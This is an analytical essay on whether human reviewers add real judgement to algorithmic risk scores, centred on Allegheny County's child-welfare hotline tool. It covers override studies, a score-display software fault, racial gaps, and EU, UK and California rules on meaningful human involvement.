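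An agency sometimes wants the tilt toward investigation. Suppose that screeners underrate long family histories, so that on high-scoring reports they believe q is half its true value. Without a default, they close reports when they believe q is below 0.20, and so miss families whose true q is as high as 0.40. An override penalty of 0.5 would lower the cut-off to a believed 0.10, which is a true 0.20, and so correct the mistake exactly. But if the screeners' beliefs were accurate, the same penalty would send every report with a q between 0.10 and 0.20 to a needless investigation. An agency should therefore find out whether its reviewers are wrong when they disagree with the score before it penalizes overrides.

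### Systems where officials rarely disagree

Officials in several European systems have overridden the computed result far less often than Allegheny's supervisors have. Spain's VioGén, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, helps police decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. The software computes a risk level from an officer's answers to a set of questions. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left the level unchanged in 95 percent of cases. That figure describes the older version of the system, which the ministry replaced with VioGén 2 in January 2025.

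Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, and the results inform decisions on parole and temporary leave. Staff can change the computed risk level, but they disagreed with it in only 3.2 percent of cases, according to a 2021 report by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. RisCanvi was still in use when Eticas audited it in 2024.

In 2014, Polish jobcentres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, linked this to lack of time and fear of supervisors' reactions, among other causes. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis.

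The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends which cases officials should act on. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. The documents indicated that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one. As in the invented hotline, only disagreement requires extra work. How much this pushes officials toward accepting recommendations depends on how long the explanation takes and what happens to officials who write many of them.

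A disagreement rate of 1 to 5 percent doesn't prove that officials defer to the computer, because they might have made nearly all the same decisions without it. They can also act on a disagreement before the result appears. A Spanish officer who thinks a woman is in danger can, when the answer to a question is uncertain, choose the one that raises the risk level, and then accept the result. Allegheny's tool leaves less room for this because it takes most of its data from existing records. Screeners there still reran it with slightly different data, but they did so to work out how it calculated scores, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of interviews by Kawakami and colleagues.

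If officials rarely disagree with the score, that is still a reason to measure how access to it affects their decisions. Officials who regularly have useful private information should sometimes reach a different answer, unless the recommendation already allows for that information.

### Time, training and blame

The same rule takes up a larger share of the time for each report in a hurried office. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team has one hour to discuss up to four reports, or 15 minutes each. If a written justification takes five minutes, it uses a third of that time. In Allegheny, where a report takes 30 to 60 minutes, it would use between a twelfth and a sixth. The western county's supervisors also handle the reports that their teams don't reach, and on busy days they decide these alone. A rule that slows teams down could therefore leave more families' cases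 for one person to decide.

Workload also varies within an office. In 2019 Allegheny had 4 screeners at work on weekend evenings and 15 on weekday afternoons. An override that takes little effort on a quiet afternoon may be much harder when the phones keep ringing, so the agency should compare override rates by shift. If supervisors override 40 percent of defaults on quiet shifts and 15 percent on busy ones, and the reports are similar, they are probably leaving some defaults in place because they lack time.

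But overloaded staff don't always defer to the score. In late 2017, staff departures, medical leave and a rise in calls overwhelmed Allegheny's screeners. They began sorting reports into three piles (serious, possibly serious and probably not serious) before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the last pile turned out to have high-risk scores. The county had no monitoring to detect this, and frontline managers didn't report it. Allegheny County DHS describes the discovery as lucky. The county already required staff to run the tool before they finalised a decision, but this rule wasn't enough because it set no limit on how long a report could wait. The county then gave the screeners more support and began tracking how long each report waited for a score and for a decision.

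Training affects whether staff can judge when to disagree. In Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), all 18 screeners who answered a follow-up survey felt adequately prepared to use the tool, but only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately. In the same survey, 94 percent said they understood what the score predicted and 89 percent said they understood its data sources. Yet the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and one asked a researcher to explain it. The county had changed the model between the two studies, and some of the staff had probably changed too, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on trainees' own accounts of what they understand. A better test would be to give trainees old reports with known errors in the records and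 check whether they find the ones where the score is wrong.

Staff also disagree less if they expect it to cause them trouble or extra work. In its published questions and answers, the county addresses whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". It says that supervisors make the decisions and have full discretion, and it cites the many overrides as evidence. Those overrides do show that fear didn't stop supervisors from disagreeing. But some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback.

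Requiring supervisors to give reasons can add to this fear. If a supervisor closes a high-risk report and the child is later hurt, the file contains a signed statement saying why the supervisor rejected the warning. If the supervisor follows the default and the investigator finds nothing, most of the harm falls on the family, and nobody is likely to ask the supervisor about it. Allegheny documents and reviews overrides. An agency that reviews only overrides teaches its staff that following the default is the safe choice, so it should also review a random sample of the decisions that followed the default. It can judge both kinds of decision by what the supervisor knew at the time.

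### Voluntary scores and binding rules

Haim and Vaithianathan think agencies face a dilemma, which they call the street-level bureaucracy adherence paradox. (Street-level bureaucracies are agencies whose frontline staff have wide discretion.) If staff are allowed to ignore a tool, it may have little effect and fall out of use. If the agency forces them to follow it, the score replaces the judgement it was meant to support.

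They propose a compromise in which every report with a high or very high score is presumed to go forward unless the team overrides the presumption and gives its reasons. They argue that automation bias is less of a danger when a whole team discusses each report than when a screener works alone. But the presumption would apply very widely. In the county's session records from after the launch, about 35 percent of children had high or very high scores, and over the whole study period the county sent forward about 42 percent. If teams always followed the presumption and the total stayed the same, they could send forward few low-scoring children with grave allegations. To include more of them, teams would have to override the presumption often or investigate many more families. A narrower threshold like Allegheny's would reduce this problem.

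The evidence for both sides of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. The studies in the western county and Colorado give no good evidence that a voluntary score loses its effect over time. Allegheny's supervisors overrode more than a third of defaults even though overrides required written reasons and approval, so a fairly strong rule still left them considerable freedom. None of these counties compared its rule with another, and the same staff might have produced different results under different rules.

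Staff may also neglect a voluntary score for reasons that a stronger rule wouldn't fix. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool among Douglas County's teams, who struggled more with interpreting the scores. A clearer display would address that more directly than requiring the teams to justify each disagreement.

An agency can also require staff to consider the score without requiring them to agree with it. The screener would record a judgement of the current allegation before seeing the score. The screener would then open the score, choose whether to investigate, with neither option preselected, and give a one-sentence reason for either choice. This prevents staff from ignoring the tool and requires the same paperwork whichever option they choose. The agency could then require a supervisor's approval only for the kinds of disagreement it has found to be dangerous,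 such as closing a report on an infant with a very high score.

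## Checking whether the reviewers' disagreements improve decisions

To learn whether disagreement helps, an agency has to compare the cases its reviewers overrode with cases they could have overridden instead. Reviewers add judgement if the cases they overrode turn out better than the same number of flagged cases chosen at random.

Suppose a tool flags 100 reports for investigation and screeners close 30 of them. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 would end in harm to a child if none were investigated. Among 30 reports chosen at random, about six, or 20 percent, would then end in harm. If only about two of the 30 closed reports (6 percent) later end in harm, the screeners have picked well. If about six do, the screeners have done no better than choosing at random.

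With so few reports, a good result could be due to chance. If the 30 reports had been chosen at random, they would include two or fewer harmful ones only about 2 times in 100, but four or fewer about 21 times in 100. An agency that found four should collect more cases before concluding that its reviewers' disagreements improve decisions.

### What a fair comparison needs

The random 30 must have the same scores as the closed 30. Suppose the flag covers scores of 18, 19 and 20 in equal numbers, with harm rates of 12, 18 and 30 percent. The average harm rate is 20 percent, but if screeners closed only reports scored 18, the rate among the closed reports would be 12 percent even if the screeners knew nothing beyond the score.

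A harder problem is that investigation changes outcomes. The screeners sent the other 70 reports to investigators, so nobody can observe what would have happened if they had closed those too (the selective labels problem). If the screeners chose at random and visits prevent half of all harm, the closed reports will show 20 percent harm and the investigated ones 10 percent, as if the screeners had closed the most dangerous reports. If the agency counts removals instead, the bias reverses, and closed reports will look safe however badly the screeners chose.

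The agency can still learn something if it counts harm in hospital records and assumes that visits don't, on average, make children less safe. The harm among the investigated reports is then the least they would have suffered without a visit. If harm is 6 percent among the closed reports and 15 percent among the investigated ones, a random 30 would have had at least:

0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 15% = 12.3%

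The screeners therefore did better than the lottery, however much the visits helped. If there is more harm among the closed reports than the investigated ones, either poor choices or useful visits could explain it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the screeners chose well.

No agency could close high-risk reports at random to get a better benchmark, but it can more easily test overrides in the other direction, where the default is to close a report and a screener sends it for investigation anyway. The agency can send a small random sample of the reports it would have closed to investigators who don't know which reports are in the sample. If they confirm maltreatment in 12 percent of the screeners' picks and 4 percent of the sample, the screeners chose better than chance. The test will lead to some needless visits. Where cases are assigned to officials at random, an agency can also use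 the differences between strict and lenient reviewers, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did with judges.

Even a sound test of harm will undervalue some overrides. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe an Allegheny report with a score of 20 that a screener wanted to close because the child was already in juvenile custody. The child may well have come to harm later, but an investigation of the home would have been of little use.

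### Allegheny's wrong scores

Allegheny County unintentionally tested its screeners' judgement when its tool displayed some wrong scores after the launch in August 2016. Some of the software's live database queries returned zero when the true value was higher, so the formula could treat a family with a long record as one with a short record. Most scores were right or nearly right, and in about 10 percent of cases the score was off by more than five points, according to a later paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The errors mostly made scores too low, on average by about one point.

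Accounts differ on how long the fault in the tool lasted. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it occurred in the tool's first year, and Cheng and colleagues say it affected scores until December 2017. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to February 2019 and report that the screeners didn't know about the fault.

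In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports that displayed similar scores but should have displayed different ones. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, they found:

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners therefore did not simply follow the score, including at the top of the scale. They investigated reports that should have carried the "mandatory screen-in" label about as often when the label was missing as when it appeared, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

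Screeners corrected less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with the same displayed score and adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. The investigation rate was 12 percentage points higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points lower when it was too high. Perhaps screeners find it easier to spot a danger that isn't reflected in the score than to dismiss a high score as wrong. They may also prefer a needless visit to a missed case.

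The evidence is most worrying for reports labelled mandatory, which screeners could close only with a supervisor's approval. The 2020 paper found that screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label but 57 percent of those mislabelled, and took this as a sign that they resisted wrong labels. In the later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared wrongly labelled reports with similar unlabelled reports. The odds of an investigation were about two and a half times as high for the wrongly labelled reports, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services.

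Both findings can be true, because screeners may have resisted the wrong labels to some extent and still followed them too often. But the later analysis had only 41 wrongly labelled reports, and its result (p = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' own 1 percent threshold. If the 57 percent comes from about as many reports, its margin of error is 15 points either way, so the difference from 66 percent could also be due to chance. This is weak evidence of slight automation bias, and it gives the county a good reason to test its approval rule.

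### Did the screeners notice the errors?

The 2020 paper suggests that screeners could tell when a score was too low, but screeners who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern. The county's database still showed the correct records, so a screener who read a long history there would have investigated the family whatever score the tool displayed. The services that families received are also weak evidence that the screeners were right, because investigators may have responded to the same history.

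The errors the fault caused weren't random, either, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score, which would explain why screeners investigated them even more often.

Screeners don't seem to have ignored the tool altogether. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it, with a sharp jump in the launch month. The label was often missing, but most of these reports still displayed fairly high scores, and the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family histories in general.

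Researchers can't tell whether screeners noticed the errors or followed their own information. They would need to know how screeners, before the tool existed, treated the kinds of reports it later mis-scored, but they can't identify those reports because neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. The safest conclusion is that screeners used their own information to protect many children from scores that were too low. To do this, they needed the original records and the time to read them. A list of reasons beside the score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check.

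### Senior and junior screeners

Allegheny's first screeners had another advantage, since many had learned to judge reports without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether this mattered by sorting 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven seniors had each handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it. Sixteen juniors had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

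Seniors and juniors received reports with similar scores, but the seniors' reports went to investigators more often at every score. After the study's adjustments, the difference was almost 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 points at a score of 20. It narrowed because juniors followed the score slightly more closely. Their investigation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each additional point of score, compared with 0.8 for seniors.

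Juniors were no worse at handling the faulty scores. On reports without the mandatory label, a score that was too low was associated with a higher investigation rate, by 14 percentage points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary staff. Seniors may have been better at persuading supervisors to close reports whose scores were too high, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

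The study measured patterns in decisions but not their quality, so it can't show whether senior staff caught more danger or ordered more needless visits. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and a score might not capture that complexity. Still, as senior staff leave, a hotline will eventually have no one who has worked without the tool. Practising on old reports without scores would give new screeners some of that experience.

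### A narrower racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened to Black and white children if the score had made the decisions. They imagined a rule that investigates every report with a score of 15 or more, and compared it with what screeners did between August 2016 and May 2018:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (imagined rule) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
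| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |

The gap under the screeners' decisions was therefore less than half the gap the rule would have produced. The rule was never county policy, and its cut-off of 15 gives one of the widest gaps of all the cut-offs the researchers tried, but the screeners' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off. The later paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which counts reports instead of children, found a gap of 15 points for the score alone and 9 points for screeners both before and after the launch.

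A smaller gap is not in itself greater accuracy. Let a be the share of the rule's investigations that screeners close, and b the share of its closures that they investigate. If they disagree equally often for both races, even by drawing lots, the remaining gap is:

20 × (1 − a − b)

In Cheng and colleagues' figures, a is about 33 percent and b is about 42 percent, so choosing at random would have cut the gap to about 5 points. The actual gap of 9 points is therefore no evidence that the screeners chose well when to disagree.

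Among children the rule would have sent for investigation, screeners closed the reports of 31 percent of Black children and 35 percent of white children, so they did not override the rule more readily in Black children's favour. The study gives these overrides as 22.3 percent for Black children and 17.6 percent for white children, but those are shares of all children of each race. The racial gap in investigations narrowed mainly because the rule would have sent a larger share of Black children for investigation.

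In 2021, Cheng's team observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who gave more substantial reasons for disagreeing. They thought the score ignored serious allegations and overstated the risk in families that relied on public services. Some also tried to correct for biased reporting of Black families. One screener recommended investigating a report that scored only 11 because it combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems. These are plausible uses of private information, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data and can't show how often such reasoning was right.

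By the study's measure, the rule was more accurate than the screeners, at 51.0 percent compared with 46.5 percent. The measure counts an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a closure as correct if neither happened. The screeners objected that relatives sometimes report each other out of spite and that courts place some children for reasons other than abuse. The rule's accuracy is also based on outcomes that followed the screeners' decisions. Grimon and Mills faced the same problem in Colorado and tried a range of assumptions about what the missing investigations would have achieved.

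The tool's builders and the county reply that the tool should be compared with the screeners' earlier decisions, since nobody proposed letting the score decide. The county's 2024 review cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used reports unaffected by the tool to account for other changes over time. They found that the gap in removals among investigated children fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2. This is a stronger argument than the case against the tool based on a rule that lets the score decide, but it also concerns only a gap and doesn't show that the right children stayed at home.

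The builders' evidence on accuracy is more relevant to the objection. According to Cheng and colleagues, Vaithianathan's team found that children with higher scores on the tool's second version had more hospital stays for injuries. Some of the racial gap in scores may therefore reflect a real difference in danger. If so, narrowing the gap could leave Black children without help. Cheng and colleagues accept that a gap may be justified but do not say how much of this one was.

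The faulty scores also complicate the racial comparison. Cheng and Chouldechova found that displayed scores were more often too high for white children than for Black children. At the same displayed score, reports on Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the display errors. An agency that looked only at displayed scores would have blamed its screeners for a difference that came mostly from software errors.

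No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to reanalyse the display error or Cheng and colleagues' comparison. The evidence from courts is less encouraging. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, in which people shown a score predicted better than people without one but worse than the score alone. Hotline screeners also know what the caller said, but an agency can't assume that they use that information well.

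### Routine checks

An agency can collect most of the evidence it needs as part of its ordinary work. The most valuable check is still to withhold the score from screeners for a small random share of households, perhaps 5 percent.

The agency needs to check for software faults separately. Each night it can recalculate a random sample of the day's scores, before the files change, and compare them with the scores screeners saw. It can also count how often each input comes back as zero. A sudden rise in the number of families with no recorded history would probably have exposed Allegheny's fault within weeks.

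The agency should plant wrong scores only in training cases, since a false score on a live report could endanger a child. Half the trainees might see an old file with its correct score of 17, and the other half the same file and records with a score of 8. If 70 percent of those shown the 17 choose to investigate and 45 percent of those shown the 8 do, the wrong score changed about 25 decisions in 100. The trainer should also ask whether the score looks wrong and which record doesn't fit it. The answers separate trainees who noticed the error from those who followed their own reading of the file, which the Allegheny data could not do. Some planted scores should be too high and require a supervisor's approval to override, because Allegheny's screeners may have deferred too much to scores like these. Trainees may be more alert than screeners on a busy shift, so good results in training are only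 a minimum standard.

Second readers can judge a sample of decisions, some that overrode the score and some that followed it, without knowing the score or the original decision. Two readers should judge some of the same files to check how often they agree. If each would investigate half the files, they will agree on 50 percent by chance. Agreement on 60 percent would mean that their verdicts are too unreliable to use in assessing the reviewers' decisions.

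Reviewers' written reasons become useful when the agency sorts them by type and tracks the outcome of each case. "The father moved out last week" is probably new information. "The family has a long history" repeats what the score includes, and "the score seems too high" contains no fact about the family. If reports closed for one type of reason turn out no better than reports picked at random, supervisors should stop accepting that type of reason. In 2024, Allegheny County listed giving screeners feedback on which overrides help or harm as a future task.

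An individual screener's results may reflect chance. If 16 screeners each closed 30 flagged reports at random, with an average harm rate of 20 percent, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would have two or fewer harmful reports and look as skilled as the screeners in the opening example. The agency should pool several years of results before it rewards or retrains anyone.

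The agency should compare outcomes as well as investigation rates across racial and income groups. If harm follows 12 percent of closed reports on Black children and 6 percent of those on white children with the same scores, screeners may be overlooking danger to Black children even if they investigate both groups equally often. If investigators confirm maltreatment less often in one group's homes, that group may be receiving more needless visits.

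### When to change or withdraw the tool

Poor overrides don't always mean that the tool is bad, and good ones don't always mean that it is useful. The response should depend on which part failed:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Displayed scores don't match recalculated ones | Turn off the affected scores until the fault is fixed, and review the decisions made with them |
| Overridden cases do clearly better than random ones with the same score | Keep the discretion, and consider narrowing the default |
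| Overridden cases do no better than random ones | Retrain staff, and restrict the kinds of override that fail |
| Planted errors often change decisions | Change the display or the approval rule, then test again |
| One group has more missed harm or more needless visits | Find out whether the score, the default or the overrides cause it, and suspend that part if the problem continues |
| Children fare worse when screeners can see the score | Withdraw the score |
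| A large enough test finds no worthwhile benefit | Withdraw the score |

The agency should set the thresholds for these responses before launch. For example, it might withdraw the score if serious injuries are more common in the group with access and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. It should also state the smallest benefit that would justify the tool's cost, and how many reports it will need to detect a benefit of that size. If the tool may be endangering children, the agency should act sooner and hide the scores while it investigates, since screeners can still work from the call and the records.

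## What the law requires of the reviewer, and what the person scored may see

The EU, the UK and California apply strict rules to important decisions that a computer makes alone, and lighter rules or none when a person decides. The scored person's rights, including the right to an explanation, therefore depend partly on whether the human review is real. An agency that has tested whether its reviewers add judgement already has most of the evidence it would need to defend their role in law. These laws don't bind a county hotline in Pennsylvania or Colorado, but an American agency can still use them as a standard.

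### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A child-protection agency would normally need such a law. Police tools come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

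Article 22 may apply to a hotline even if a screener signs the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that if the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

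The judges wanted to make sure the customer could get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one, and the bank couldn't because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling doesn't establish how much reliance is too much. In the tool's first full year, Allegheny's supervisors investigated 63 percent of the reports labelled mandatory, which is far from "almost all". Spanish police left the computed risk level unchanged in 95 percent of cases, which looks much closer. But SCHUFA sold its scores to someone else. When an agency calculates its own scores, the main question is whether its staff really made the decision.

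A high rate of agreement between staff and the score doesn't show whether the score is deciding cases. An agency has a better defence if it can show, from cases where the score was hidden, that its staff would mostly have decided the same way than if it can show only that they were able to override the score. It should check high and low scores separately. If screeners close all reports with a score of 1 without reading them, the score decides those cases, even if staff often disagree with it on other reports.

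*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The corresponding part of the law on police data, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now contains the same test.

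The new law also allows more automation. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British hotline that used mental health and drug treatment records, as Allegheny does, would probably need specific legal authority to make decisions based on a score alone.

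The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 31, says the reviewer should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The review has to happen in every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. A committee that sets a default to close reports with scores of 12 or less has not reviewed any of those reports. If the default takes effect before anyone has looked at a report, the decision is probably automated, even if the family can appeal afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* separates human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a review someone can request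 after an automated decision.

This guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the consultation closed on May 29, 2026, and that the ICO planned to publish a final version in the summer. In November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described ICO guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that a separate code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, was also still to come. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

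The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires the developer of a "high-risk" system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, resist automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

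These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes some tools for policing, courts and access to public benefits. It doesn't name child-protection investigations, so it is unclear whether it would cover a hotline tool.

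California's privacy regulator counts human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with this part. The regulations apply to businesses, so they don't cover a county agency.

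### What a regulator would ask for

These rules can be turned into five facts that an agency should be able to prove:

| Fact | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Authority: the reviewer can change the result | Written rules on who can override, and records of how managers treated staff who did |
| Information: the reviewer has more than the score | Logs showing that the reviewer opened the call notes and original records |
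| Time: the reviewer can consider the case before the decision takes effect | Minutes spent on each case, broken down by shift |
| Competence: the reviewer can tell when the score may be wrong | Results from training cases with planted errors |
| Change: review sometimes alters the outcome | Decisions recorded before and after the score appears, and results from cases with hidden scores |

None of the rules sets a minimum time for a review. But a reviewer who has two minutes for a family with hundreds of records can't consider much of the data, whatever their formal authority.

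Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier warning that decisions might count as automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is important because reviewers may agree with a good recommendation for sound reasons. An agency that required its staff to disagree with, say, 10 percent of recommendations would push them to reject correct ones.

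Some reviewers would pass the legal test while using the score badly. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied would do poorly on competence, but they reversed their own decisions so rarely that nobody could say the computer was deciding for them. The test can detect reviewers who simply follow the score, but it can't show whether the tool benefits anyone.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

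Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks rules like these mistakenly expect people to do things they often can't. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and compared their demands with research on how people use algorithms. That research suggested that people often can't judge how accurate an algorithm is, and that they often follow wrong advice and override good advice. Telling them to watch for automation bias doesn't enable them to resist it.

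Green also argues that when oversight fails, the rules requiring it make a flawed tool seem safe and let the agency and the developer shift the blame to the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it.

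Agencies appear to use human review to answer criticism of their tools. According to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a strongly critical article, New York City's child welfare agency says its algorithms need no public oversight because they only choose cases for employees to review. One of them uses 279 variables, and the agency's yearly disclosures don't explain in detail how caseworkers use the results. But being chosen for more attention can greatly affect a family, even if an employee makes every final decision.

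The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports that organisations have been inconsistent in how they provide meaningful human involvement. That fits Green's concern, but it could equally mean that organisations need clearer rules.

The best reply to Green is that reviewers sometimes do what the rules expect. Allegheny's screeners investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and the teams in the Colorado trial probably did better than the score alone would have. Removing the reviewer at a hotline would also leave nobody to consider the call. But these results come from particular offices, and most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The evidence supports Green's demand that each agency test its own reviewers, but not the broader claim that people can't provide useful oversight.

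Two studies could settle more of this dispute, but nobody appears to have done either. The first would compare agencies that meet all five conditions in the table with agencies that don't, measuring how often their reviewers catch planted errors and whether their overrides beat random choice. If the agencies that meet the conditions did no better, Green would be right that the rules require something people can't do. The second would test whether the rules legitimise bad tools, by examining whether agencies that rely on human review adopt less accurate tools or keep failed ones for longer.

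### What Allegheny tells families

Human review can also mean that the scored person is told less. In the EU and the UK, some rights to an explanation apply only if the decision was automated, so an agency that proves its screeners make the decisions themselves may have to explain less to the family. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people affected by many high-risk systems the right to an explanation of the system's role, even when a person made the decision.

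*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers couldn't learn their scores, and gives several reasons. Erin Dalton, who directed the county's human services department, worried that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they needed. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners, was torn about sharing something so complex. When a judge once demanded a family's score, the county resisted because it didn't want the number to influence the case. The department's 2018 FAQ also presents tight control of scores as a way to reduce stigma.

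The county doesn't seem to have announced a change since then. Neither its April 2024 research review nor its public page on the tool, as of late October 2026, gives a rule for families, so a parent's lawyer should ask for the current policy in writing.

In 2022, Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share scores with families if it kept its scoring tool after testing, and a manager there called withholding scores unethical. Douglas County said it would share scores on request. Oregon did not share them.

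### What courts have required

The best-known American ruling on access to a score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge referred to the results and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret.

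The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could see the results and check the information behind them, since it came from public records and his own answers. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The report must also include warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the tool is based on group data, and that researchers have questioned whether it rates minority defendants too high.

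This is a weak safeguard. Loomis could correct a wrong conviction date, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave a correct date too much weight. The court also relied on judges to limit the influence of a high score, although the experiments and field studies of judges suggest that a warning may not be enough.

European law entitles people to more of an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the explanation could show how different data would have changed the result.

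The CJEU also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides what the person may see. The company can't simply refuse, as SCHUFA did when it told an applicant her score but withheld the data and weights behind it.

For a hotline score, such an explanation could use the formula the developers built. Suppose a child's estimated chance of removal is 14 percent, and two earlier reports that belong to another family have added 1.0 to the weighted sum. Removing them divides the odds by e:

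(0.14 ÷ 0.86) ÷ 2.72 ≈ 0.06, a chance of about 6 percent

The agency could tell the parent, "Without these two reports, the estimate would have been 6 in 100 instead of 14." The parent could then explain that the reports concern someone else.

### Errors, gaming and stigma

Families can catch mistakes that officials can't, because they know who lives in the home and which events happened. In Allegheny County's early survey of its screeners, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. Pennsylvania deletes unfounded reports after one year and 120 days, and the tool can't use them after that. A parent who could see the list of records used for the score might notice a report that should have been deleted.

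Disclosing scores to parents would probably have exposed few of the errors caused by Allegheny's software fault. The fault mostly made scores too low, and parents have little reason to complain about that. The agency still needs its own checks to protect children.

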